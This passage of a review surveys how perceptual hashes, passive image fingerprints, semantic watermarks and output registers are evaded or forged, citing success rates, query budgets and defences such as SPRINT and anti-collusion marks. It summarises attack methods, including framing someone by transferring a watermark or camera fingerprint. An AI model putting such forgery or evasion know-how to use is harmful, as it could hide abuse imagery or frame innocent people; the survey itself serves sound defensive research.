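A forger has to alter an image so that its hash matches a particular target, or at least comes close. Struppek and colleagues did this against NeuralHash and got an exact match for 90.81% of their 10,000 photographs. Most of the altered pictures looked close to the originals, though some had conspicuous patches of colour. The researchers made the task easier by using the nearest of 20,580 target hashes for each photograph. This is a fair model of someone who wants to trigger an alarm and doesn't mind which banned image causes it, but it is less informative about how hard it is to hit one specific target.

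White-box access seems to matter a great deal for exact forgeries. In *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*, Bhatia and Meng (2022) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and recombines the best attempts, but found no exact collisions. Their images' hashes still agreed with the target hashes at a rate about six standard deviations above the 50% expected of unrelated images. If a system accepts near matches, a forger can stop well before an exact collision.

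Prokos and colleagues extended forgery to PhotoDNA and PDQ without using the internals of either. Zhang and colleagues report that this attack succeeded in 90% of PhotoDNA trials and took about four hours per image on a graphics processor. Their own attack succeeded every time at the same threshold and took half an hour on an ordinary desktop processor. But it changed the pixels more than twice as much, so some of the speedup may have come from accepting worse-looking pictures. For PDQ, both attacks always succeeded, with similar distortion, and took between four and six minutes.

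The PDQ forgeries are less alarming than their 100% success rate suggests, because the two studies counted a forgery as successful when its hash came within about 90 bits of the target, while Facebook recommends a threshold of 31. Even if hash bits were perfectly random, about four unrelated images in a million would fall within 92 bits of a given hash, so a platform with a million banned images would get several false matches for every upload, which would be unworkable. The forged images in Zhang and colleagues' test were 90.8 bits from their targets on average, because the attack stopped as soon as it reached the threshold. The experiment therefore shows that forgers can get within 92 bits quickly, but not whether they could get within 31.

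Zhang and colleagues' loose matching threshold makes their evasion results convincing but their forgery results weak. Their NeuralHash forgeries had to meet a somewhat stricter standard, a difference of at most 17 of 96 bits, and succeeded in 92% or 98% of trials, depending on the measure of visual distortion.

### Why one study found the hashes robust

Madden and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, reporting that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash were all notably robust when attacked with several black-box methods and 100 images. They argued that earlier researchers had made unrealistic assumptions about how many queries an attacker could make, how much a picture could change and how close a forged hash had to be to its target.

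The table lists their results alongside some earlier ones. The figures for Jain and colleagues and for Prokos and colleagues come from Madden and colleagues' summaries, which express success as a share of the hash's bits.

| Study | Goal | Access | What counts as success | Success rate | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | Forge NeuralHash | White-box | Identical hash | 91% | 1,190 steps on average |
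| Prokos and colleagues | Forge PDQ | Black-box | Within 30% of bits | 100% | 600,000 queries |
| Prokos and colleagues | Forge PhotoDNA | Black-box | Within 30% of bits | 83% | 2 million queries |
| Madden and colleagues | Forge any of the three | Black-box | Within 10% of bits | 0% | Up to 5,000 queries |
| Jain and colleagues | Evade PDQ | Black-box | At least 30% of bits change | 73% | Up to 8 million queries |
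| Prokos and colleagues | Evade PhotoDNA | Black-box | At least 30% of bits change | 90% | 30,000 queries |
| Madden and colleagues | Evade PhotoDNA | Black-box | At least 30% of bits change | Up to 92% | Up to 5,000 queries |
| Madden and colleagues | Evade NeuralHash | Black-box | At least 30% of bits change | Up to 28% | Up to 5,000 queries |
| Madden and colleagues | Evade PDQ | Black-box | At least 30% of bits change | Up to 1% | Up to 5,000 queries |

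Madden and colleagues make a good point about how close a forgery should be to count as a success. Ten per cent of PDQ's bits is about 25, which is close to Facebook's threshold of 31 and much more realistic than 90. They say they know of no black-box study that had achieved a forgery this close. But their attacker also had less than a hundredth of the queries that Prokos and colleagues used for PDQ, so we can't tell from their result whether the attack failed because of the stricter standard or the smaller number of queries. To find out, someone would have to run a long attack with a strict threshold.

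The choice of standard affects their evasion results in the opposite direction. A platform that follows Facebook's advice will miss a copy once about 12% of its PDQ bits have changed, so an evader doesn't need to change 30%. Madden and colleagues' best attack evaded PDQ with 64% of images when 10% of the bits had to change, and with 10% of images when 20% had to change. The rate at Facebook's threshold should lie between those figures, well above the 1% on which they base their verdict. At the 10% level, the best attacks also evaded NeuralHash 99% of the time and PhotoDNA 100% of the time. Even by their own strict standard, 92% of images evaded PhotoDNA, so it's hard to see why they count it among the robust hashes.

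The attacker in this study sees the full hash after every query. An attacker with that access most likely has a copy of the program, and copies exist for all three hashes. Only computing time would then limit the number of queries. The study's limit of 5,000 queries would make more sense for a hash that runs on a company's server, where the company could notice and block a flood of requests, but such a server would probably return only whether a picture had matched, or nothing at all.

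Newer attacks also need fewer queries. In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms*, Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues (2026) used language models to evolve better attack programs and tested forgery on 30 pairs of images. The evolved programs succeeded at least about as often as existing black-box attacks, with substantially fewer queries and less distortion. The study combined success, queries and distortion into one score, where lower is better for the attacker. Evolution reduced the best starting program's score by 41.2% for NeuralHash, 38.3% for PDQ and 34.0% for pHash, but by only 8.1% for PhotoDNA. These percentages are not success rates, and 30 pairs is a small sample. Still, a hash may not stay safe for long if its only protection is that attacks need many queries.

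Madden and colleagues attribute part of the robustness they found to noise. A tiny change to a picture flips a few bits of its hash more or less at random, which makes it difficult for a black-box attacker to tell whether an alteration has helped. They propose adding more noise by having the system deliberately flip some bits of each hash. When they flipped 10% of the bits, the best evasion rate against PhotoDNA fell from 92% to 27%.

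This defence was tested with the same kinds of attack as before, and an attacker who knew about the random flips might find a way around them. If the system flipped different bits each time, for example, the attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly and average the results. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) tests its own method of protecting eight perceptual hashes under harder conditions, with a white-box attacker who knows the hash, the threshold and the defence.

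Randomly flipping hash bits also makes genuine copies harder to match. Flipping 10% of a PDQ hash changes about 26 bits even when the picture is unaltered, which is most of the 31-bit difference Facebook's threshold allows. The platform would have to miss more genuine copies or loosen the threshold.

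## Can an image's own traces reveal which model made it?

A newly generated picture has no earlier copy for a perceptual hash to match, so an investigator has to identify its source from the traces the generator left in it, called a passive fingerprint. Researchers can now read these traces very accurately in untouched pictures, but most of their methods fail when someone alters a picture to hide its source.

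### Where the traces come from

The idea comes from camera forensics. Tiny manufacturing flaws make each camera's sensor add its own faint noise pattern to every photograph. In *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018) suspected that an image generator's many layers of filtering might leave similar marks. They studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the leading image generators, which learn to make pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones.

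For each picture *X*ᵢ, the researchers used a denoising filter *f* to estimate the scene, then subtracted it to get a noise residual:

*R*ᵢ = *X*ᵢ − *f*(*X*ᵢ)

They assumed that each residual was the sum of a fingerprint *F*, shared by all of a generator's pictures, and random noise that differs between pictures. Averaging many residuals cancels most of the noise and leaves an estimate of *F*. If the noise is independent between pictures, averaging 512 residuals shrinks it to about 1/23 of its original size. To attribute a new picture, the researchers compared its residual with every fingerprint on file and chose the closest. This method correctly attributed about 90% of pictures from 20 GANs and two cameras. *Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025), a review, describes a later design that kept the comparison but used a neural network to learn the fingerprints.

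Much of the trace seems to come from upsampling. Many generators start with a coarse grid of numbers and enlarge it repeatedly. Each enlargement applies the same small filters at every position, so any flaw recurs at regular intervals. A regular pattern produces a peak in the picture's frequency spectrum, which measures how strongly each wave pattern is present. *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) averaged the residuals of 1,000 pictures per generator and found strong peaks for every GAN tested. Diffusion models, which make a picture by gradually removing noise and have largely replaced GANs, mostly have regular patterns too, though *Boon or Bane* (Klier and Baier, 2026) reports that these are fainter.

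Many current generators first produce a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then expands into pixels. *DNA* points out that related models often share a decoder. The decoder's traces can therefore identify a family of models, but an investigator has to look for subtler traces of the main network to identify the exact version.

In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan tested which parts of a picture carry the trace. Their classifier still worked after they removed the broad patterns, which contain most of the visible scene, but its accuracy collapsed when they removed the fine detail. They also added the fine texture of one generator's pictures to real photographs and to a plain grey field. The stronger the added texture, the more often the classifier attributed the image to that generator. This is good evidence that the classifier relies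 on fine texture and not on the subjects the generator tends to depict. It also shows that someone can add the trace to a picture the generator didn't make.

### From traces to a source

A detector extracts features from a picture and uses them to assign the picture to a source. The simplest features are pixel statistics. For example, a program can count how often a pixel of one brightness sits next to a pixel of another. With 256 brightness levels, this gives a table of 65,536 counts for each colour channel.

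Other detectors use the frequency spectrum. *PRISM* (Ricco, Onofri and colleagues, 2025) calculates a separate spectrum for the red, green and blue parts of a picture. It divides each spectrum into 64 rings, with broad patterns near the centre and fine ones near the edge. For each ring, it averages the strength of the waves and their phase, which describes how the waves line up. This reduces a picture of any size to 3 × 64 × 2 = 384 numbers. A linear classifier then finds the combinations of these numbers that best separate the sources. It was right 92.04% of the time on six generators, and 81.60% on average across four other collections of pictures.

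The most accurate detectors learn their own features from examples. Livne and his co-authors cut each picture into patches of 64 × 64 pixels, classify every patch with a small neural network, and average the results. In a test on 20 generators, combining a picture's patches raised accuracy from 86.9% for a single patch to 98.6%. Their full system identified the source of 98.9% of pictures in a set from 25 recent generators, and 95.0% in a less tidy set from 27 that included commercial models.

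If investigators can run the candidate models themselves, they can also check which one reconstructs the picture with the smallest error, since a generator tends to reconstruct its own pictures more accurately than others. *DNA* uses this tendency first to identify the model family and then to choose among its members, and it was right 89.11% of the time on a test with 24 models in six families. The approach can't be used on a commercial generator whose owner keeps the model private.

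### New and closely related generators

These accuracy figures mostly come from closed-world tests. *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) notes that few studies address unknown sources, and most of those cover only GANs or identify a generator's general design rather than the specific model.

*Attribution as Retrieval* treats attribution as a search, which makes it easier to keep up with new generators. The investigator keeps a database with a few example pictures from each generator, and the software finds the example whose traces most resemble those of the query. To reduce the influence of the scene, the software uses only the last three of the eight bits that encode each colour value, where differences are too small to see. Adding a generator takes a few examples and a brief adjustment of the network, not retraining from scratch.

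So far, the method gives up a lot of accuracy for this convenience. With ten examples per source, it was right 54.0% of the time in a test with eight generators and real photographs, where guessing would score about 11%. It recognised 98.5% of pictures from an older GAN but only 13.1% of those from Wukong, a diffusion model that other researchers had grouped with Stable Diffusion. When Livne and his co-authors ran it on their two sets of modern generators, it scored 24.0% and 17.7%. They had an interest in beating it, but the method's own published results also suggest that it struggles with closely related models.

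Their classifier can also reject unknown sources by giving no answer when its confidence is low. The researchers trained it on 17 generators and tested it with ten others mixed in. It scored 0.875, where 1 would mean naming every known source correctly and rejecting every unknown one. It did worst on fine-tuned versions of generators in its training set, which it attributed to related generators with high confidence. This is a serious weakness because many of the hundreds of thousands of models in public libraries are variants of a few popular ones.

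### Mistaking a generator for a camera

Generator traces can also implicate a person's phone. Forensic examiners link a photograph to a camera by comparing the photograph's noise residual with the camera's noise fingerprint, much as Marra and colleagues did for GANs. Examiners usually accept a score above 60 as a match.

Klier and Baier compared 150 pictures from ChatGPT 5 and Adobe's Firefly Image 4 with the fingerprints of 22 smartphones. At the standard threshold, every ChatGPT picture matched every phone, and the false positive rate for Firefly was 61%. Someone who knows nothing about camera noise could therefore generate an abuse image to frame a neighbour, and a standard test might wrongly attribute it to the neighbour's phone.

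The false matches came from an anomaly in the corner of the generated pictures. When the researchers compared only the central part of each picture, the false positive rate fell to zero for both generators. The sample was small and the phones were old, so these rates may not hold elsewhere. But the rates for whole pictures were high enough to show that a score above 60 no longer proves that a photograph came from a particular camera.

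The researchers also ran the comparison in the other direction, using fingerprints made from just three pictures per generator and resolution. Pictures from the same generator at the same resolution had median scores above 60,000 for Firefly and 500,000 for ChatGPT, leaving little doubt about the match. When the resolution differed, the medians fell to between 31 and 34, about the same as for ordinary smartphone photographs. A user could therefore escape this test unintentionally by asking for a wider picture.

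Forgers can also deliberately copy a camera's fingerprint. *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (2026) examines a test that looks for signs of this copying.

### Removing and forging the traces

Yao and Juarez tested 14 fingerprinting methods against deliberate attacks, using small pictures of faces from 12 generators: six GANs, three diffusion models and three variational autoencoders, which learn to compress pictures and rebuild them. The attackers could make only changes too slight to notice, and an attack could count as a success only if the method had originally attributed the picture correctly.

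The researchers considered three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has full access to the detector. A second attacker knows only which generators are on the detector's list, but can collect images from each and train a substitute detector to practise on. The third knows nothing and applies everyday edits, such as compression or resizing. None of them has access to the generator's internal workings, although the University of Edinburgh's 2026 announcement of the study describes the strongest attackers as having full access to the image generator.

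White-box removal succeeded more than 80% of the time against 11 of the 14 methods. Attackers with only a substitute detector succeeded more than half the time against nine of them. The table gives results for eight of the methods as percentages, with white-box figures for the best attack.

| Features | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Removal, white-box | Removal, substitute detector | Removal, JPEG | Removal, resizing | Forgery, white-box | Forgery, substitute detector |
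|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by a standard neural network | 98 | 100 | 78 | 34 | 49 | 100 | 6 |
| Frequency statistics of small blocks | 95 | 100 | 93 | 45 | 81 | 99 | 14 |
| Neighbouring pixel values | 91 | 98 | 85 | 46 | 51 | 52 | 11 |
| Difference from real images, in frequencies | 84 | 31 | 71 | 7 | 69 | 3 | 7 |
| Decline in strength at high frequencies | 79 | 99 | 100 | 48 | 99 | 26 | 26 |
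| Noise residual | 67 | 100 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 98 | 0.5 |
| Difference from real images, in pixels | 64 | 91 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Colour saturation | 24 | 59 | 13 | 3 | 12 | 10 | 2 |

The noise residual, which is close to the original 2018 idea, and the comparison with real images in pixels both held up well unless the attacker had white-box access. They are much less accurate than the best methods on unaltered pictures, but can be more accurate under attack. When the attacker has a substitute detector, the standard neural network's accuracy falls from 98% to about 21%, while the noise residual's falls from 67% to about 60%.

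A method can have a low attack success rate without being secure. The saturation method resists many attacks, but it is right only 24% of the time even without an attack. White-box removal succeeded only 31% of the time against the frequency comparison with real images, but an attacker who knew less succeeded 71% of the time. The white-box attack relied on an imitation of the feature extractor that was probably poor, and a better imitation might well have raised its success rate.

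Everyday edits also removed fingerprints. Slight resizing did so more than half the time for six of the 14 methods. Light JPEG compression did so less than half the time for every method, though close to half for several. Many websites shrink and compress pictures more than the researchers did, so some of these methods could fail without any attacker. Results for the standard neural network varied so much between runs that its averages for compression and resizing are not very informative.

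Better training can probably solve much of the problem with everyday edits. When Livne and his co-authors added compressed, blurred and resized copies to their training data, their classifier handled such edits much better, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell only from 98.9% to 98.0%. They did not test it against a deliberate attacker. The standard neural network in Yao and Juarez's study was almost as accurate on its own task, but white-box attackers defeated it every time.

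Forgery was harder than removal because the attacker had to make the detector attribute the image to one particular wrong generator. White-box forgery still succeeded more than 97% of the time against four methods. Without access to the detector, the highest success rate was 26%, and for ten methods it was about 11% or less. Much of that success could be luck, since a successful removal that shifted the attribution to one of the other 11 generators at random would hit the chosen target about 9% of the time. If so, the attacker would have little control over which developer got the blame.

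On average, traces of diffusion models and variational autoencoders were harder to remove but easier to forge than those of GANs. These differences varied a great deal between detectors, so no type of generator was consistently safe.

The results for substitute detectors somewhat favor the attacker, because the researchers tried several versions of each attack and counted a success if any worked. An attacker who can't check the real detector wouldn't know which version to use. But attacks designed for a particular detector might do better than these general ones.

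### Keeping the test secret

Most of these detectors share a weakness: an attacker can rebuild them, or train a good imitation, and practise. Yao and Juarez (2025), in *SPRINT*, propose a detector that tests each picture on a secret task. It works in three steps:

1. For each generator, the verifier uses a secret key to choose 32 colour values out of the 196,608 in a small picture. There are about 10¹³⁴ possible choices.
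2. The verifier trains a separate neural network on each generator's pictures to predict those 32 values from the picture as a whole.
3. To attribute a new picture, the verifier measures how far each network's predictions are from the actual values, and chooses the generator whose network has the smallest error.

In symbols, the error for generator *j* is the average squared difference between the predicted values *p*ₖ and the actual values *v*ₖ:

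*e*ⱼ = [(*p*₁ − *v*₁)² + … + (*p*₃₂ − *v*₃₂)²] / 32

Each network learns how pixels relate in its own generator's pictures. Those relationships are slightly different in other pictures, so the network's prediction error rises. Predicting the whole picture would mostly test whether the network had learned what faces look like, and attackers could easily imitate such a network. When the network predicts only a small secret set of pixels, an attacker who trains a substitute without the key almost certainly trains it to predict the wrong ones.

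On the same 12 generators as the earlier study, SPRINT was right 99.17% of the time. Attackers who knew the method but had to guess the secret removed the fingerprint in 0.54% of cases and forged one in 0.10%. Those who trained an ordinary substitute classifier removed it in 1.02% and forged one in 0.19%. These rates were low even though the researchers let attackers change each pixel by twice as much as before. Everyday edits succeeded at most 1.24% of the time.

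The comparison with older methods is slightly unfair, because white-box attackers on those methods had the real detector, or at least full knowledge of how it worked, and SPRINT's attackers lacked the key. This is how the systems would operate in practice, but it means that SPRINT's advantage depends on secrecy. Yao and Juarez measured how much by revealing some of the 32 positions:

| Positions revealed | Removal success | Forgery success |
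|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54% | 0.10% |
| 8 | 1.20% | 0.18% |
| 16 | 16.42% | 3.18% |
| 24 | 28.62% | 5.50% |
| 32 | 68.90% | 36.88% |

A small leak does little harm, but a complete leak makes SPRINT about as easy to evade as many older methods. Even in the last row, the attackers had to train their own prediction networks. Someone who also stole the verifier's networks might do even better.

Secrecy alone may not be enough. The researchers also hid 31 of the 63 numbers in one of the older frequency fingerprints. White-box forgery fell from almost 100% to 15%, but removal still succeeded 76% of the time and the verifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 77%. They conclude that the verifier has to hide the task itself, not just some of the features. But it isn't obvious why hiding numbers from an attacker should make the verifier less accurate, so I find the leak test more informative.

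SPRINT can also distinguish very similar models. In a test on six versions of one GAN that differed only in their training data and how the developers had varied it, SPRINT identified the correct version 98.83% of the time. Attempts to remove the fingerprint using guessed secrets succeeded in 0.83% of cases. In an open-world test, the verifier trained on only one version and had to reject pictures from the other five. With a threshold that accepted 95% of genuine pictures, it wrongly accepted 2.2% of pictures from the other versions on average, though a few pairs of versions were much harder to tell apart.

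A 2.2% false positive rate makes a single match weak evidence when genuine pictures are rare. But an auditor who suspects a company of swapping models can request many pictures. If the detector accepts 95 out of 100, the company is probably using the model it promised, since the detector would accept only two or three from a typical substitute.

SPRINT's results have important limits. All the generators made faces and were trained on the same collection of photographs. The attackers could not query the detector, so the results don't show whether someone could fool a public version of SPRINT by submitting altered pictures until the answer changed. Attacks of that kind have worked well against perceptual hashes. The open-world test included no pictures altered to fool the detector. The verifier also needs pictures from every candidate generator and must train a network for each, which is practical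 for auditing a known list of models but not for tracing any picture on the internet.

A secret test is also awkward as evidence. A developer accused of producing a harmful picture would want an independent expert to check the result, and a full check would require the key. The verifier could disclose the key and then train new networks with a different one. That is easier than replacing a secret algorithm such as PhotoDNA, but everyone relying on the old key would have to switch before attackers could use it.

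## Do watermarks and records of past outputs identify generated content more securely?

A passive fingerprint is a by-product of how a generator works, so the provider has little control over how strong it is. A provider that wants people to recognise its pictures can instead insert a watermark into each one, or keep a record of everything it generates and compare suspicious pictures with that record. Either method can identify both the model that generated a picture and the customer who requested it.

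### From secret key to detection test

*Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a watermark's key from its message. The key determines how the software hides the signal, and only the provider and trusted verifiers should have it. The message is the information the signal carries, such as a customer number. Some systems add the signal to a finished image, while others build it in during generation.

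Gaussian Shading builds it in. It works with diffusion models, whose starting noise is a grid of random numbers.

1. The provider assigns each customer a string of bits, repeats the string many times and encrypts the result with a secret key.
2. Normally, the model draws each number in the starting noise from a bell curve centred on zero. With Gaussian Shading, an encrypted bit decides whether the number is positive or negative, and only its size is random.
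3. The model turns this noise into a picture in the usual way.
4. To check a picture later, the provider runs the model backwards to estimate the starting noise. It decrypts the pattern of positive and negative numbers and takes a majority vote among the copies of each bit.
5. The provider counts how many of the recovered bits agree with a customer's string. If the count exceeds a threshold, the picture matches that customer.

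The encrypted bits look random, so the marked noise is statistically the same as ordinary noise and the pictures should be just as good. The noise affects details of the scene, such as how objects are arranged, so the mark is part of the composition. Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024) call these marks semantic watermarks in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*. The watermarks' designers expect them to survive compression and editing better than faint pixel patterns.

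The threshold comes from the same calculation that gave the odds of an accidental match between perceptual hashes. Suppose a customer's string has 256 bits. An unmarked picture should agree with it on about 128 of them, and the chance that it agrees on at least *k* is:

P(*k*) = [C(256, *k*) + C(256, *k* + 1) + … + C(256, 256)] / 2²⁵⁶

For *k* = 167, this probability is less than one in a million. If a provider has 100,000 customers, each unmarked picture has 100,000 chances to match one of them, but raising the threshold to 182 bits keeps the total risk below one in a million.

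For perceptual hashes, the formula was far too optimistic because real photographs produce biased and correlated bits. It is much more reliable here because the randomness comes from the provider's key rather than the photographs. However, the guarantee applies to a randomly chosen key, and an unlucky choice could make a whole group of similar photographs match the same customer.

### A mark for each copy of a model

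A provider can give each customer a different mark only if it runs the model itself. A developer that licenses the weights to several companies can instead mark each company's copy differently, so that it can identify who leaked a copy.

*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind. The marks are called fingerprints in the paper, but they are watermarks in the sense used here because the developer inserts them into the outputs. The method adds a small module to the decoder, the part of the model that produces the final pixels. The licensee's bit string determines the module's settings, and every picture from that copy carries the string. The developer can make a new copy without further training. A separate network reads the string back with more than 99.5% accuracy.

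Two licensees can try to defeat such marks by combining their copies, which is called collusion. With earlier methods, averaging the weights of two copies gives a model that still makes good pictures but whose mark matches neither licensee well. The mark may instead match an uninvolved third licensee.

To defend against collusion, Fei and colleagues scramble each copy's module differently, reordering, rescaling and changing the signs of its internal numbers in ways that cancel out, so each copy still works normally by itself. But averaging two copies mixes numbers that no longer correspond. They measured the damage with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which scores how much a set of generated pictures differs statistically from real ones (lower is better). When two colluders combined their copies of Stable Diffusion 2, the score rose from 23 to 79, a loss of quality that makes the combined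 model much less useful.

The defence tries to make what the colluders produce useless rather than identify them. The result applies to colluders who combine their weights directly. Colluders who knew about the scrambling might do better.

### Forging a mark from one picture

Müller and colleagues found that a forger can fake a semantic watermark without the provider's model. They used a public model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, and a single watermarked picture made by somebody else. The security of these watermarks was supposed to depend on keeping the provider's model secret, so that nobody else could run it backwards.

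One of their attacks adds the stolen mark to an existing picture. In their example, a customer named Alice generates a picture of a diving cat, and the forger transfers its mark to a photograph of the moon landing. The provider would then conclude that Alice had generated the photograph with AI. The other attack generates a new picture with the stolen mark, so the forger could make Alice appear responsible for something harmful.

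The table shows how often the first attack succeeded when the researchers let it run longest. Tree-Ring, another semantic watermark, hides a ring-shaped pattern in the frequencies of the starting noise. It shows only that a picture is marked, so it can't identify a customer.

| Provider's model | Gaussian Shading: attributed to the targeted customer | Tree-Ring: detected as marked |
|---|---|---|
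| Stable Diffusion 2.1, fine-tuned on anime | 100% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 100% | 99% |
| PixArt-Σ | 96% | 84% |
| FLUX.1 | 95% | 23% |

The Gaussian Shading results are especially bad for providers because deliberate matches occurred even though only one in a million unmarked pictures would pass as marked by accident, and the system had to pick the right victim from 100,000 customers. Perceptual hashes had the same weakness: a low rate of accidental matches did not prevent deliberate ones.

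The forgeries changed the pictures considerably. Against FLUX.1, the typical error per pixel was about 10% of the full brightness range, which is easy to see beside the original. Encoding and decoding a picture with a diffusion model causes part of this damage even without an attack. A shorter attack reduced the error to about 7%, but only 26% of its forgeries succeeded against Gaussian Shading on FLUX.1. A viewer who has never seen the original may not notice either level of damage.

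An older attack, which estimates the mark by averaging 5,000 marked pictures, never worked against Gaussian Shading but worked against Tree-Ring 90% to 100% of the time. It succeeded 90% of the time against Tree-Ring on FLUX.1, where the newer attack mostly failed, so Tree-Ring's 23% in the table is no reason to trust it.

Providers can't solve the problem by adjusting the threshold, according to Müller and colleagues. A watermark that survives compression and cropping must tolerate many wrong bits, which also makes it easier to forge.

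Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings*, looked for something that distinguishes forgeries from genuine marked pictures. They first derived a limit on how accurately a forger can recover the starting noise with the wrong model. If *R* is the amount of information the forger copies and σ² is the variance of the noise, the smallest possible distortion satisfies:

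*D*min(*R*) ≥ *D*irr + σ² · 2^(−2(*R* − *I*pen))

*D*irr measures the mismatch between the forger's model and the provider's, and *I*pen is the information the forger loses because of it. As *R* grows, the last term shrinks towards zero but *D*irr remains. Under the researchers' simplifying assumptions about the noise, a forger with the wrong model can therefore never recover it perfectly, even with unlimited computing power.

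But a forger doesn't need to recover the noise perfectly. Müller and colleagues' forgeries contained errors and usually passed. More practically, Lee and colleagues found that the errors follow a pattern, which a provider can look for before it reads the watermark. They report that this check recognises forgeries in a range of black-box tests and still accepts genuine pictures after common edits. But if the forger has the same model as the provider, which is a realistic possibility for any service that runs a public model, the mismatch and the guaranteed minimum error both disappear.

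*SemBind* (2026) considers both forgers with the same model and those with a weaker public one. Its defence ties the watermark to the picture's content, so a mark taken from a picture of a diving cat should not be valid on one of the moon landing. This is a sensible response to the moon-landing attack, but it should help less when the forged picture has nearly the same subject as the original.

Forgers and people who want to hide a picture's origin can use similar tools. Müller and colleagues adapted their first attack to remove watermarks, again without access to the provider's model. Cao and colleagues describe attackers who erase a watermark by regenerating the picture with another generative model. They treat resistance to removal (robustness) and resistance to forgery (security) as separate requirements, because a watermark that survives almost any edit can still be easy to copy onto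 something else.

### What theory rules out

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that some removal is unavoidable. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without significantly reducing the quality of the content. Their proof assumes that the attacker can do two things:

- judge whether an altered output is still a good response to the original prompt;
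- make small random changes that often preserve quality and that, if repeated, can eventually lead to almost any other good response.

Under these assumptions, strong watermarking is impossible, even if the provider keeps the key and the detector secret and the attacker doesn't know which scheme the provider uses. After enough small changes, the output is practically a random choice from all the good responses and has almost no connection to the one the attacker started with. A detector that still flagged it would also have to flag a large share of unmarked content.

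The second assumption is questionable. An attacker who wants any convincing picture of a flooded street can move through many acceptable alternatives, but one who needs to keep a particular picture, with the same face and the same street sign, has far fewer, and small changes may not lead from one to another. The theorem guarantees the attacker a good response to the same prompt, which may be a visibly different picture.

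The theorem also allows for weaker watermarks that survive a specified set of edits, which would still identify content from people who make no serious effort to remove them. It doesn't rule out marks that are hard to forge. Finding such a mark would be strong evidence of where a picture came from, but its absence would mean very little.

A different limit applies to detectors that anyone can run. In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) proved that a scheme could exist whose watermarks survive editing, can't be forged and can be checked by anybody. But they concluded that building some of its parts would require a major advance in deep learning. Anybody can check signed metadata, and it is hard to forge, but it doesn't survive much handling.

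A provider could compute a short summary of how a picture looks, sign it digitally and hide the signature in the picture as a watermark. Anyone could then recompute the summary and check it against the signature. But the summary would have to stay the same after harmless edits and change whenever the picture meaningfully changed, even though attackers could run the same software. That requires a perceptual hash that resists white-box attacks, and NeuralHash shows how hard that is to achieve.

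The hidden signature is also fragile. Gaussian Shading can identify a customer when only about 70% of the bits are right, but a common type of digital signature has 512 bits and becomes invalid if even one is wrong. The watermark would need to carry many more than 512 bits to correct errors.

Keeping the detector secret avoids this problem, but then everyone has to trust its operator. The secret passive detectors described earlier involve the same tradeoff.

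### Keeping a record of every output

Instead of watermarking its pictures, a provider can store a fingerprint of each one in a register. When someone asks about a picture, the provider computes its fingerprint and searches the register for a close match. Because the pictures are unaltered, they lose no quality and contain no mark for a forger to copy. A match also points to one particular output, and if the provider has kept that output, a person can compare the two pictures.

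Hashes take up much less storage than the original generation data, which Lee and colleagues assume a large service can't feasibly keep for every picture. A PDQ hash takes up 32 bytes, so a service that generates 10 million pictures a day would need about 117 gigabytes for a year's worth of hashes, which would fit on an ordinary laptop.

Accuracy is a bigger problem, because the register can be no more accurate than its hash. After a year, the service would have to compare each query with 3.65 billion entries. At the limit Kazempourradi and colleagues suggest, one false match per ten million comparisons, each query would produce 365 false matches. Even at the much lower rate measured for NeuralHash on unblurred faces, an unrelated portrait would match about two entries on average. The number of false matches would grow as more years of pictures were added.

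Edited photographs cause another kind of false match. If someone asks an AI service to brighten a real photograph slightly, the service stores the hash of the result. That hash is almost the same as the original's, so the original now matches an entry in the register of AI outputs. A watermark would avoid this mistake because only the edited version would carry it.

A register of past outputs that relies on perceptual hashes is no harder to evade than other systems that use them. Keeping the hash function and register private makes it harder for attackers to practise evasion, but common edits can still defeat some hashes.

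A register also records what customers have made. If its entries are linked to accounts, anyone with access can look up a picture and find out who generated it. Police could use this to trace an abuse image, but a government could just as easily use it to identify whoever generated a satirical cartoon. Storing only hashes reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because someone who already has the picture can hash it and search for a match.

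A register also cannot cover models that people run on their own computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can generate pictures without contacting the developer, so the developer has no outputs to record. If one of these models could have made a picture, finding no match in the register is almost no evidence that the picture is real. Developers can build watermarks into the weights before release, but anyone who has the weights can try to remove them.

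### Recovering a lost label

Watermarks and hashes can also restore signed metadata after a platform has stripped it. When a picture is made, the software signs a record of its origin and stores a copy of that record in an online repository. It either hides an identifier in the picture as a watermark or stores the picture's perceptual hash with the record. Someone who later finds a copy of the picture without its metadata can read the identifier or compute the hash, look up the record and check its signature.

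Signing a record protects it from undetected changes but doesn't prove that it belongs to a particular picture. In the C2PA standard, the signed record normally contains a cryptographic hash of the original file, which links the two. A screenshot or compressed copy has a different hash, so only a watermark or perceptual hash can link it to the record, and both can be forged.

A forged match could therefore link a fabricated picture to the record of a news agency's genuine photograph. It could also link a genuine photograph of a massacre to a record from an image generator, giving the people responsible an excuse to dismiss it. These forgeries may be more convincing than an ordinary fake because the signature on the linked record is valid.

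The simplest protection is to show the original picture next to the recovered record. Anyone who looked up the forged moon landing would then see that the record belongs to a picture of a diving cat. A service could also require the watermark and the perceptual hash to lead to the same record, so that a forger would have to defeat both. Neither precaution helps much if the forger has altered only a small but important detail.

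### What European rules now require

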